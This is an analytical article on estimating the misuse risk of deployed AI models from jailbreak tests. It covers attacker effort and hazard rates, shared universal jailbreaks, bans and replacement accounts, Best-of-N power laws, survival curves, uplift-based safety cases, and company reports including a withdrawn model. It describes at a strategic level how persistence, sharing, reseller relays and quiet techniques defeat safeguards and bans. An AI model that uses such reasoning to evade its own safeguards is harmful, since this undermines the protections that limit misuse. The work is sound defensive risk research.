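The rule for hours also applies to attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

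In an invented example, 10,000 people attack the seven-hour safeguard. Most leave after six minutes, some stay for two hours, and one in a hundred works for 50 hours. The last column shows the results for a safeguard ten times stronger, with a median of 70 hours.

| Hours per person | People | Chance of success | Successes | Successes against the stronger safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 1% | 89 | 9 |
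| 2 | 900 | 18% | 162 | 18 |
| 50 | 100 | 99% | 99 | 39 |
| All | 10,000 | 3.5% | 350 | 66 |

Assuming every attacker spends the mean effort of 0.77 hours would predict about 734 successes, more than twice the correct number, while assuming the median of 0.1 hours would predict only about 99.

In this model, using the mean number of hours can only overestimate the number of successes, because each extra hour adds less to a person's chance of success than the hour before. The 100 most persistent people work 5,000 of the 7,700 hours, but they can't produce more than 100 successes. They would probably have succeeded without most of those hours.

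Making the safeguard ten times stronger cuts successes by a factor of only 5.3. Successes among people who leave after six minutes fall almost tenfold, from 89 to nine. But the 100 most persistent people spend 50 hours each, which is long enough for 39 of them to get through a 70-hour safeguard. This group's share of all successes rises from 28% to 60%.

A further tenfold improvement would have a larger effect, cutting successes by a factor of nearly nine to about 7.5, because even 50 hours is a short attempt on a 700-hour safeguard. When everyone's effort is short compared with the safeguard's strength, the number of successes depends almost entirely on total effort, so an estimate based on mean effort is nearly right. The spread matters most when the safeguard is strong enough to stop typical users but not the most persistent ones.

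Stronger safeguards also make the estimate depend more on the people we know least about. Suppose only ten people, rather than 100, worked for 50 hours. Successes against the original safeguard would fall modestly, from about 350 to 260, but successes against the 70-hour safeguard would fall from about 66 to 30. Overcounting these people by 90 in 10,000 would therefore more than double the estimate for the 70-hour safeguard.

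### When people share a jailbreak

So far everyone has had to break the safeguard alone. If the first person to succeed publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it, and the main question becomes whether anyone succeeds at all. For independent attackers who spend e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, Littlewood and colleagues give the chance that nobody succeeds as

exp(−λ(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …)).

Only the attackers' total effort matters here. In the example it is 7,700 hours, and a safeguard 100 times stronger than the original would have only about a 0.05% chance of withstanding it. To reduce the chance of a first success to 5%, the safeguard would have to be about 15,000 times stronger than the original.

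Littlewood and colleagues called this formula very naive, because it treats many small attacks as equal to a few large ones. If 9,000 people spend six minutes each pasting the same jailbreak, they learn little more in their combined 900 hours than one person would in six minutes. But the conclusion still holds in the example, because the 100 most persistent people alone would have about a 99% chance of breaking the safeguard that is 100 times stronger, provided they don't all try the same things.

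A provider in this position can hardly prevent a first success, but it can limit how long the jailbreak works. If people spread the 7,700 hours evenly over a month, a first success against the safeguard that is 100 times stronger takes about 1,010 hours of work on average, or roughly four days. If the provider needs a week to notice and repair the weakness, and the search starts again afterwards, a working jailbreak is available about 64% of the time. Doing both within a day would cut that to 20%.

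In this model, the share of time depends only on the ratio between the repair time and the time to a first success. Repairing weaknesses ten times faster therefore has the same effect as making the safeguard ten times stronger. Faster repair is probably also easier in many cases, because a company can cut the repair time from a week to a day by reorganising its staff, whereas nobody knows how to make a safeguard ten times stronger on demand. But the repair time is counted from the first success, which the provider may not notice if the attacker keeps quiet.

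Sharing can matter more than individual effort even when it reaches only some people. If one in ten people in the example came across a working jailbreak, about 1,315 would succeed against the seven-hour safeguard instead of 350. People can also share failed attempts. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a list of passwords that don't work has some value because it saves the next person from trying them.

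### What bans add

A ban ends an attempt that might otherwise have succeeded. Suppose the provider bans attackers at a rate β of one per hour of work. If a person has unlimited patience but only one account, either a success or a ban must eventually come first, and the chance that it is a success is

λ/(λ + β).

With the seven-hour safeguard this is 0.099/1.099, or about 9%. Without bans, the same person would be certain to succeed in the end.

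Bans work best against the most persistent people, whom a stronger safeguard does least to stop. If nobody in the example could return after a ban, bans would cut total successes from 350 to about 166. The successes of the 100 most persistent people would fall from 99 to nine. Those of the people who leave after six minutes would fall only from 89 to 84, because few of them stay long enough for the provider to catch them.

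Most of that benefit disappears if they come back with new accounts. Someone who uses ten accounts in succession has about a 61% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.91^10). If only the 100 most persistent people did this, about 61 of them would succeed instead of nine, and the total would rise to about 218.

If attackers can replace a banned account instantly, bans hardly change how much work a success takes. If replacing an account takes c hours, bans multiply the average work per success by 1 + βc. An attacker who needs two hours to get each new account would spend about 30 hours per success on average, compared with ten without bans. If each account took four hours, the average would rise to about 50. A provider can therefore increase the work attackers must do by catching them sooner or by making accounts harder to replace, but neither helps much without the other.

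All this assumes that bans come at random. But noisy techniques probably attract bans sooner, so attackers may choose slower ones that the provider is less likely to notice. The formula also doesn't apply to a reseller relay whose customers never see the ban.

### Learning and running out of ideas

A constant hazard rate means that attackers learn nothing from failed attempts. That can be wrong, for example when an attacker is guessing a password. If there are 100 possible passwords and the attacker never repeats one, the first guess has a 1% chance of being right. If the first 50 guesses are wrong, the 51st has a 2% chance, and if the first 99 are wrong, the last is certain to work. The chance rises because each failure rules out one password, even if the attacker becomes no more skilled.

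Littlewood and colleagues expected learning to raise the hazard rate in this way. They also thought the rate could fall, because attackers will usually start with the ideas that seem most promising. The two tendencies might roughly cancel out, making a constant rate a fair approximation, but Littlewood and colleagues regarded this as a question for experiments.

The next table applies a rising, a constant and a falling hazard rate to the same 10,000 people. Each rate gives a median time to failure of seven hours, so an evaluation that reported only the median would give the same result for all three. The chance that the safeguard holds for T hours is 2^(−(T/7)^k), with k = 2 for the rising rate, 1 for the constant rate and 0.5 for the falling rate.

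| Hazard rate | Successes after 0.1 hours | After 2 hours | After 50 hours | Total | Total with a 70-hour median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | 50 | 100 | 151 | 30 |
| Constant | 89 | 162 | 99 | 350 | 66 |
| Falling | 716 | 279 | 84 | 1,079 | 377 |

The totals differ by a factor of seven. If the rate rises, almost nobody succeeds quickly, and the few persistent attackers account for two-thirds of the successes. If it falls, most successes come from people who try for six minutes, and there are so many of these people that the safeguard performs badly even though its median is unchanged. Testers could help settle which case applies by publishing how many attackers had succeeded after ten minutes, an hour and a day.

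Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, some working with Littlewood's group, tried to measure such things in the 1990s by letting students attack real computers. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment that the researchers believed was the first of its kind. The targets were 22 workstations that other people were also using. The researchers wanted 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year engineering students with a strong interest in computers. They chose people of similar skill because they had no good way to count skill as part of effort.

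Later experiments led Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, to suggest a model with three phases. Attackers begin with a learning phase, in which they seldom succeed. A success in this phase is mostly luck, according to a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997). In the standard attack phase, they succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they have to invent new methods, and success becomes rare again.

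During the standard phase, the times between successes followed an exponential distribution, which is what a constant hazard rate produces. This somewhat supports the simple formula, but only for the middle of an attack. The students were also breaking into an ordinary computer system with many known weaknesses, and they could succeed more than once. A well-defended AI model may have few standard attacks that still work, in which case attackers would reach the innovative phase almost at once.

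In a hypothetical example, the hazard rate is 0.01 per hour for the first five hours, 0.2 for the next ten and 0.02 after that. Someone who stops after five hours has a 5% chance of success. The chance rises to 65% after ten hours and 87% after 15, but only to 90% after 30. A safeguard would therefore prevent many more successes by making people quit during the learning phase than by discouraging them after 15 hours.

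The phases also affect how to interpret an expert tester's result. The expert has already finished most of the learning phase, possibly on other models, so the measured time leaves out most of the learning a novice would still have to do. Someone who copies a published jailbreak also skips the learning phase but doesn't gain the expert's skill, so they may have to start from the beginning if the jailbreak stops working.

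### People with different skills

Attackers differ in skill as well as effort. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) model the expected time to break into a component of an industrial control system as depending on the component's known weaknesses and the attacker's skill. Tests of AI safeguards usually give a time only for experts.

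When attackers differ in skill, the average hazard rate falls over time even if nobody gets worse. Suppose a tenth of attackers have a rate of 0.9 per hour and the rest have a rate of 0.01. The average starts at 0.099, the same as in the first example. The skilled attackers soon succeed and leave, so the average among those still trying drops to 0.026 after two hours and 0.011 after five. Similar filtering occurred in the studies of warnings and bans, but there the less determined people left first.

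If skill and effort were unrelated, this mixture would produce about 222 successes among the 10,000 people, compared with 350 if everyone had the average rate. A tester who extrapolated from the rate in the first hour would therefore predict too many successes.

The risk also depends on whether the skilled people are the persistent ones. Suppose the seven-hour median applies only to 100 experts and everyone else takes ten times as long. About 126 people succeed if the experts are the 100 people who work for 50 hours, but only about 66 do if the experts are among those who leave after six minutes, even though the number of experts and the total effort are the same. State-linked groups probably combine skill with persistence, and many curious users probably have little of either, so the higher figure seems closer to the truth.

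### Why success follows something like a power law

Requests also differ in difficulty. A model may answer one harmful request after three tries and refuse another thousands of times. These differences have the same effect as mixed skills, and experiments with repeated sampling have measured that effect in detail. In these experiments, researchers send many varied versions of each request and count the request as broken if any version gets a harmful answer.

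In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues published *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which found that the average success rate followed a power law across many models. If N is the number of attempts per request, the pattern is

−log(success rate) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model and on whether the request is text, an image or sound. Once the success rate is high, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of requests that have not yet been broken. That share keeps falling as attempts increase, but much more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict.

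The slow fall comes from a small number of very hard requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) used the earlier experiment's results on 159 harmful requests. It found that for each request, the chance of failing every time shrank exponentially with more attempts, as expected, while the average across requests followed a power law. After many attempts the easy requests have all succeeded, so the average depends on the hard ones.

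If every request had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, only about one in 1,000 would fail ten times in a row. If the chances were instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average would still be 50%, but the share of requests that failed all k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), or about 9% for ten attempts and 1% for 100.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law only if the distribution of difficulty also follows one near zero. This explains an exception in the original results. The attack broke Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, faster than any power law because it succeeded on every request within the number of attempts allowed, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

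They also found a better way to predict the exponent b. They estimated how difficulty varied between requests and calculated the curve from that, instead of drawing a line through the average success rates. On artificial data with a known answer, this method needed between 100 and 10,000 times less computing to reach the same accuracy.

Predictions still depend on what is assumed about requests that have never succeeded. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models each request's unknown chance of success with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and updates it after each result. Suppose a request has failed 100 times in a row. If every chance of success seemed equally likely beforehand, the request has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,000 attempts. If most requests seemed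 nearly impossible beforehand (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1), that chance is about 21%.

The power law may not be exact. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested five open-weight models and found that the law's exponent drifts as attempts increase. In Biroli's model, the share of unbroken requests eventually falls faster than a fixed power law would predict. A developer who extended the old law far beyond the tested range would therefore overestimate how many requests stay unbroken.

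Biroli fitted the statistical model to as many as 100 variations per request and used it to predict success after 10,000. The analysis included requests for which no variation succeeded, treating them as censored observations. The predictions held up, including on requests left out of the fitting, but the AI models tested were small, with three to nine billion parameters.

These laws describe attackers who don't learn. Each attempt is independent of the last, and Biroli explicitly excludes methods that adjust after each answer. The laws fit software that sends random variations fairly well, but they don't fit the operator who argues with a model for hours or a lab that keeps the few techniques that work and drops the rest.

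### Survival curves for jailbreaks

Medical researchers have long had methods for analysing censored data. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) applied them to AI agents in *Helpful to a Fault*. Their automated attacker planned a harmful task in stages, reacted to the agent's answers, and made a new plan if the old one failed. It could try ten plans of up to ten messages each, on 176 versions of 44 harmful tasks.

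For each task, the researchers recorded which plan worked first, and they treated tasks that survived all ten plans as censored. They plotted the share of tasks broken after each plan as a Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard way to show such data. The sum of the curve's heights is lower when a safeguard delays failure. If an attacker breaks half the tasks with its first plan and none after that, the sum is 5. If it breaks the same half only with its tenth plan, the sum is 0.5, although the final success rate is 50% both times.

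Talokar and colleagues scored how much of each harmful task an agent completed, from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 28.0 with up to five plans and 32.3 with up to ten, and GPT-5.1's average rose from 29.7 to 34.1. The second five plans added little, as one would expect if some tasks were easy and others nearly impossible. Better attackers might still have got the agents to complete the remaining tasks, since the later plans were the same kinds as the earlier ones.

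Survival methods can also estimate what changes the hazard rate. The researchers compared six other languages with English, task by task. For the Gemini 3 Flash model, attacks in Urdu had a hazard rate between 1.18 and 2.08 times the English rate, with 95% confidence. For Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model, the rate in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times the English rate. Qwen3-Next seems to have failed to finish the harmful tasks in Telugu because it used its tools badly, so the lower rate doesn't mean it was more careful in that language.

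The same analysis would work for human testers. A company could compare experts with novices, or attackers who risk a ban with those who don't, and report a hazard ratio for each comparison.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Some answers are so rare that a test may never produce one, yet they appear after release because people send the model so many requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such answers from small tests. If request i has a chance pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of n requests does so is

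1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one will do so about 63% of the time, even though each request would look safe in a test.

The risk often comes mainly from a few very effective requests, so Jones and colleagues forecast how effective the best request will be as the number of requests grows. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the trend. Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the best request's chance of succeeding. Suppose the best of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance and the best of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. The method then predicts a chance of about one in 15,000 for the best of 10,000 requests and one in 780 for the best of a million.

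Jones and colleagues tested this on questions written by a language model about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, the method underestimated the best request's chance of success 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a lognormal distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

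Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer were less accurate. Even with 1,000 test requests, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. A smaller experiment with complete answers gave similar results, but it covered only 10,000 requests for each substance tested.

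*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics to estimate the chance that the worst of n new requests will exceed a chosen danger level. The data contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of these rewordings to testing and used the other 70% to stand in for use after release. Nearly every request must have had rewordings in both parts. This makes the forecast easier than it would be after a real release, when people ask for things the testers never thought of.

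Jones and colleagues acknowledge a similar assumption, that requests after release are a larger sample of the same kind as those in the test. Real attackers, however, adapt to the model's answers. The uneven spread of effort makes this more serious, because persistent people send a disproportionate share of the harmful requests. In the invented example, the top 1% account for 65% of the effort. If they also adapt the most, the forecast is least reliable for their requests, which matter most.

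A provider could reduce the problem by continuing to forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the most dangerous requests as they arrive and updating the trend, so the data would include new techniques once people began to use them. This would work best against people who improve their methods gradually, since someone who arrives with a finished jailbreak leaves no trend to follow.

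## How can a developer estimate the risk of a deployed model?

A developer can measure how much its safeguards slow down people trying to misuse the model, then combine the result with estimates of how many people try, how long they keep going and how much damage a success would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a hypothetical company could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low.

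The simplest safety case is that a model can't do anything dangerous enough to matter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes this argument from one that relies on safeguards. A developer needs the second argument once its model has dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues deal with this second kind because their company's model could help a beginner cause large-scale harm. Their argument therefore depends on how well the safeguards hold up against people who keep trying to get past them.

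### Turning tests into an effort estimate

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of a dangerous project. Testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many hours each tester has spent by the first answer, the second, and so on. This gives a curve of answers against hours for each tester, rather than a single time to failure.

The curve matters because getting further answers can still take work after someone has found a jailbreak. In a public test described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), people who already had seven of the eight forbidden answers needed at least three more hours of active work to get the last one.

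The company tests bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would have little time left for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but learn when the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the company adds that time for each ban. If a tester works for 20 hours and triggers three bans, and a new account takes eight hours, the effort counts as 44 hours.

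Testers can't legally use stolen keys or false identities, so experts have to estimate how much time these would save a criminal. They could eliminate almost all of the delay a ban would otherwise cause, since customers who reach the model through a reseller's relay may not notice a ban.

Repairs are also hard to test if jailbreaks are rare. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variants of each jailbreak that testers find, giving them to different testers and seeing how long each one keeps working.

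The company then combines the curves and extends them beyond the tested range. Most of the earlier choices are cautious, because the testers are more skilled than most beginners, know at least as much about the safeguards, and can start with the easiest requests. The extension is less reliable, because a test lasting a few weeks gives little evidence about someone's sixth month of work.

### The uplift model

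The next step is to estimate how many people the extra effort would stop. Clymer and colleagues consider beginners with less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience. They count only projects that last more than two weeks as attempts. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who works for time t, and f(t) describes how long people keep working. The integral is simply the average chance of success across people with different amounts of persistence.

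The model's uplift is the risk with the model minus the risk without it. (The paper's equation for the risk without the model uses the success curve for the unguarded model, which seems to be a misprint.) For a real product, the risk without the model should include what people could do with other companies' models.

Safeguards change p(t). If a beginner can use Q answers a day, r answers take r/Q days with an unguarded model. Getting past the safeguards adds a delay E(r), which comes from the testers' curves, so

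p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

A person who gets the same answers after a delay is as likely to succeed as before, but some people will give up first.

In a hypothetical example, ten people a year start a project that needs 300 answers. Only people who get all 300 can succeed, and each of them has a 1% chance. A model without safeguards provides the answers in 60 days, at five a day. Safeguards add 120 days, and the same work without the model takes a year.

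| Situation | Days needed | Share of people who keep going that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 365 | 0.5% | 0.0005 |
| Unguarded model | 60 | 20% | 0.02 |
| Guarded model | 180 | 2% | 0.002 |

The unguarded model adds 0.0195 expected successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.0015, so the safeguards remove about 92% of the uplift. They do this only by making the project take longer than most people are willing to work on it, and they don't make it impossible for anyone.

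### Which inputs are measured?

Only the delay E(r) comes directly from testing safeguards, though it also includes the experts' adjustment for bans and the extension beyond the tested range. Experts use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to help estimate Q and the success curve for the unguarded model. They guess the other inputs, which are the number of attempts, how long people persist, the damage from a success and the chance of success without the model.

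The guess about persistence matters as much as the measured delay does. If 4% of people in the example, rather than 2%, would keep going for 180 days, the guarded model's uplift would rise from 0.0015 to 0.0035, even though the test results would be the same.

Risk models for hacking also depend on experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Mavroudis and Papadatos, 2025) presents nine models that separately estimate how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. Separate estimates are useful because a safeguard that deters new attackers may not reduce how often existing ones attack.

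A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains how to handle the experts' uncertainty. Experts give a range for each input, and a computer repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and calculates the total risk each time. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is if the experts' ranges are right, but it can't reveal a mistake they all share.

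Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they think a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. Two assumptions are particularly doubtful for the people described in threat reports. They treat attempts as independent, although people share jailbreaks and accounts. They also assume that safeguards affect a project only by making it take longer, although safeguards can lead someone to switch to another AI model.

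### Updating the estimate after release

The company that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps testing after release, because far more people can then look for weaknesses. Its testers work for months, search the internet for jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, as a malicious user might. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the company's limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

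Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that nobody could fix, to check whether a company that acted within a month would be in time. With their example settings it would be, because people still needed time to use the answers, so the risk took three months to exceed the limit.

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, but news of a working jailbreak might attract people who had never considered such a project, and the risk would then reach the limit sooner. A month is also too long for misuse that causes harm within hours, such as a fraudulent e-mail or an attack on a website. Clymer and colleagues leave these threats to future work.

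### Which inputs matter most?

A developer needs a broader list of inputs to estimate the risk from fraud and hacking as well as from long projects. The uncertainty ratings here are rough judgements.

| Input | Best kind of evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of malicious users | Staff review of a random sample of accounts, after linking those that belong to the same person | High; for biological weapons, mostly a guess |
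| Effort distribution | Company logs of hours and attempts per person, with people who are still trying treated as censored | High, especially for the most persistent people |
| Hazard rate | Timed tests with many experts and novices, including those who fail | Moderate for experts, high for novices |
| Ban and return rates | Company records, plus test accounts that staff ban and then try to replace | High, because companies miss some returns |
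| Sharing | Searches of forums and black markets, and counts of accounts using a known jailbreak | High, because private sharing is hard to see |
| Repair time | Company records from a jailbreak's first use to its repair | Low from the date of the report, high from the first use |
| Chance that success leads to harm | Trials in which novices attempt realistic tasks, and reports from victims and police | Moderate for fraud, very high for catastrophes |
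| What substitutes would have provided | The same trials with other models and ordinary tools | Moderate, but it changes within months |

Researchers have begun to collect evidence for the last two rows. *Script Kiddie Uplift* reports an experiment in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at hacking tasks. Those who had AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on studies of people and measure how much more harm a model enables than conventional tools do.

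In the previous section's invented population of 10,000 malicious users, about 66 a year get past a safeguard with a median time to failure of 70 hours. If half of those 66 could have got equally good help elsewhere, and 1% of the other half cause serious harm, the result is 0.33 extra harmful incidents a year. The next table changes one input at a time to show how much each one matters.

| Input | Range tried | Incidents per year | High result divided by low |
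|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that success leads to harm | 0.1% to 10% | 0.03 to 3.3 | 100 |
| Successful users without an equally good substitute | 5% to 90% | 0.03 to 0.59 | 18 |
| Users who come across a working shared jailbreak | 0% to 10% | 0.33 to 5.3 | 16 |
| Number of malicious users | 3,000 to 30,000 | 0.10 to 0.98 | 10 |
| People who work for 50 hours | 10 to 300 | 0.15 to 0.72 | 5 |
| Bans | One per hour with no returns, to none | 0.09 to 0.33 | 4 |
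| Median time to failure | 35 to 140 hours | 0.18 to 0.58 | 3 |

The ranges are guesses, and different ones would change the order. With these ranges, the time to failure, which companies and institutes test most carefully, has the smallest effect on the estimate. Testing it more precisely would hardly improve the estimate while the chance of harm could be anywhere between 0.1% and 10%.

Repair time affects risk because users share jailbreaks. If one in ten users would find a published jailbreak and it always worked, there would be 5.3 incidents a year. If repairs meant it worked only one day in ten, there would be about 0.8.

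The effort distribution matters much more if only persistent people can do the harm. If only people who work for 50 hours could complete the dangerous project, raising their number from 10 to 300 would multiply the risk by 30 instead of five.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI do in practice

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report explains how the company met its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard requires safeguards that are robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic considered it infeasible to confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe, so it aimed to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm.

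Anthropic's reasoning is otherwise similar to the uplift model. It assumed that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak that kept working. Anthropic could train a new classifier against a reported jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. It expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

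Anthropic tested whether a jailbreak would help novices plan how to obtain an infectious virus. It compared three groups of eight people. Those with a jailbroken model did no better than those with only internet search, while those with an unguarded model did significantly better. This suggests that counting every jailbreak as full access to an unguarded model would overstate the risk. But the groups were small, and the experiment tested only one jailbreak.

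Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) put the catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". The company had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreaks since May 2025, which fit its earlier expectation, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those that testers reported privately. Its searches of private forums had also found none, though it couldn't tell whether none existed or it hadn't reached the right forums.

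According to the report, test results are hard to translate into real-world risk, partly because the characteristics and skills of threat actors are uncertain. It contains no estimate of how many people try or how long they persist. Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring, which searches past conversations for jailbreaks, because it hadn't found the results useful enough. Such monitoring could also help measure how long people keep trying, though giving it less priority may be a sensible use of staff.

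Any estimate also assumes that the safeguards are switched on. Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, disclosed a case where they weren't. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on models used them without the biological classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026, in about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged.

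Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. But the gap covered the period of the February report, so the company had assessed the risk without knowing about the gap. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues make a separate claim that safeguards will stay in place, and support it mainly with the company's own procedures. The contractor case suggests that this claim needs regular testing too.

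ai.rud.is also points out that hacking has no formal risk rating in Anthropic's policy, although it influenced much of the August report. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because hacking campaigns and weapons projects may be visible only across many requests. Those records could also show how long people persist, at least within the 30 days.

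OpenAI's approach is also qualitative. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, although Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also made Astra refuse more often for accounts the company considered high-risk, and initially limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers.

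The improvement is large, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much effort real attackers would make. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average, compared with two or three for the older model. Someone willing to try 50 times would almost certainly succeed against either model. As with OpenAI's tests of reasoning extraction, though, a few techniques could work nearly every time despite the low average, and the average doesn't account for classifiers and bans.

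OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, adds that the company retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Such retesting is good evidence that old weaknesses stayed fixed, but weaker evidence of how well the model resists people who look for new ones.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. The US government had issued an export control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

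The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could check it by repeating the tests.

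Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The government may have worried less about these particular flaws than about what else the technique could unlock. Testers had not yet found a universal jailbreak, which is some evidence against that worry but can't rule it out.

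Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The case shows that a company can cut off access within hours, as Clymer and colleagues' plan requires in extreme situations. It is weaker evidence of how long a repair takes, because the 19 days without Fable 5 included negotiations and government review. It also shows how disruptive a withdrawal is when a company can't separate risky users from the rest. Companies may hesitate to take that step voluntarily, so developers who rely on it in a safety case should state in advance what would trigger it.

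### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

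- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily attackers can find the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it.

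Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Under these rules, the Amazon researchers' jailbreak would probably get level 0 too, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for a single decision, but it could weaken standards over time. If two equally capable models have the same weakness, each company could point to the other's model and call its own jailbreak harmless.

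The four scores cover several inputs in the table above, including substitutes and sharing, but not how many malicious users there are or how long they persist. The scale can therefore help a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, but to estimate the risk, the company would still need to know who is likely to use the jailbreak.

### Objections to numerical estimates

Rare, highly persistent people probably account for most of the catastrophic risk, and they leave almost no data. No statistical method can make up for the missing data, but a developer can start from its risk limit and calculate what would exceed it. In the uplift example, suppose the limit is 0.01 extra successes a year, or one per century. The guarded model would exceed it if about 67 people a year tried instead of ten, or if more than about 10% of them kept going for 180 days instead of 2%. Experts may find it easier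 to judge whether those figures are plausible than to guess the true ones.

That reply works less well for skilled groups. The example gives everyone a 1% chance of success, and Clymer and colleagues' model covers only beginners with little money. A single well-funded team might have a much better chance than all ten beginners together. A developer would need a separate estimate for such teams and would have even less evidence to base it on.

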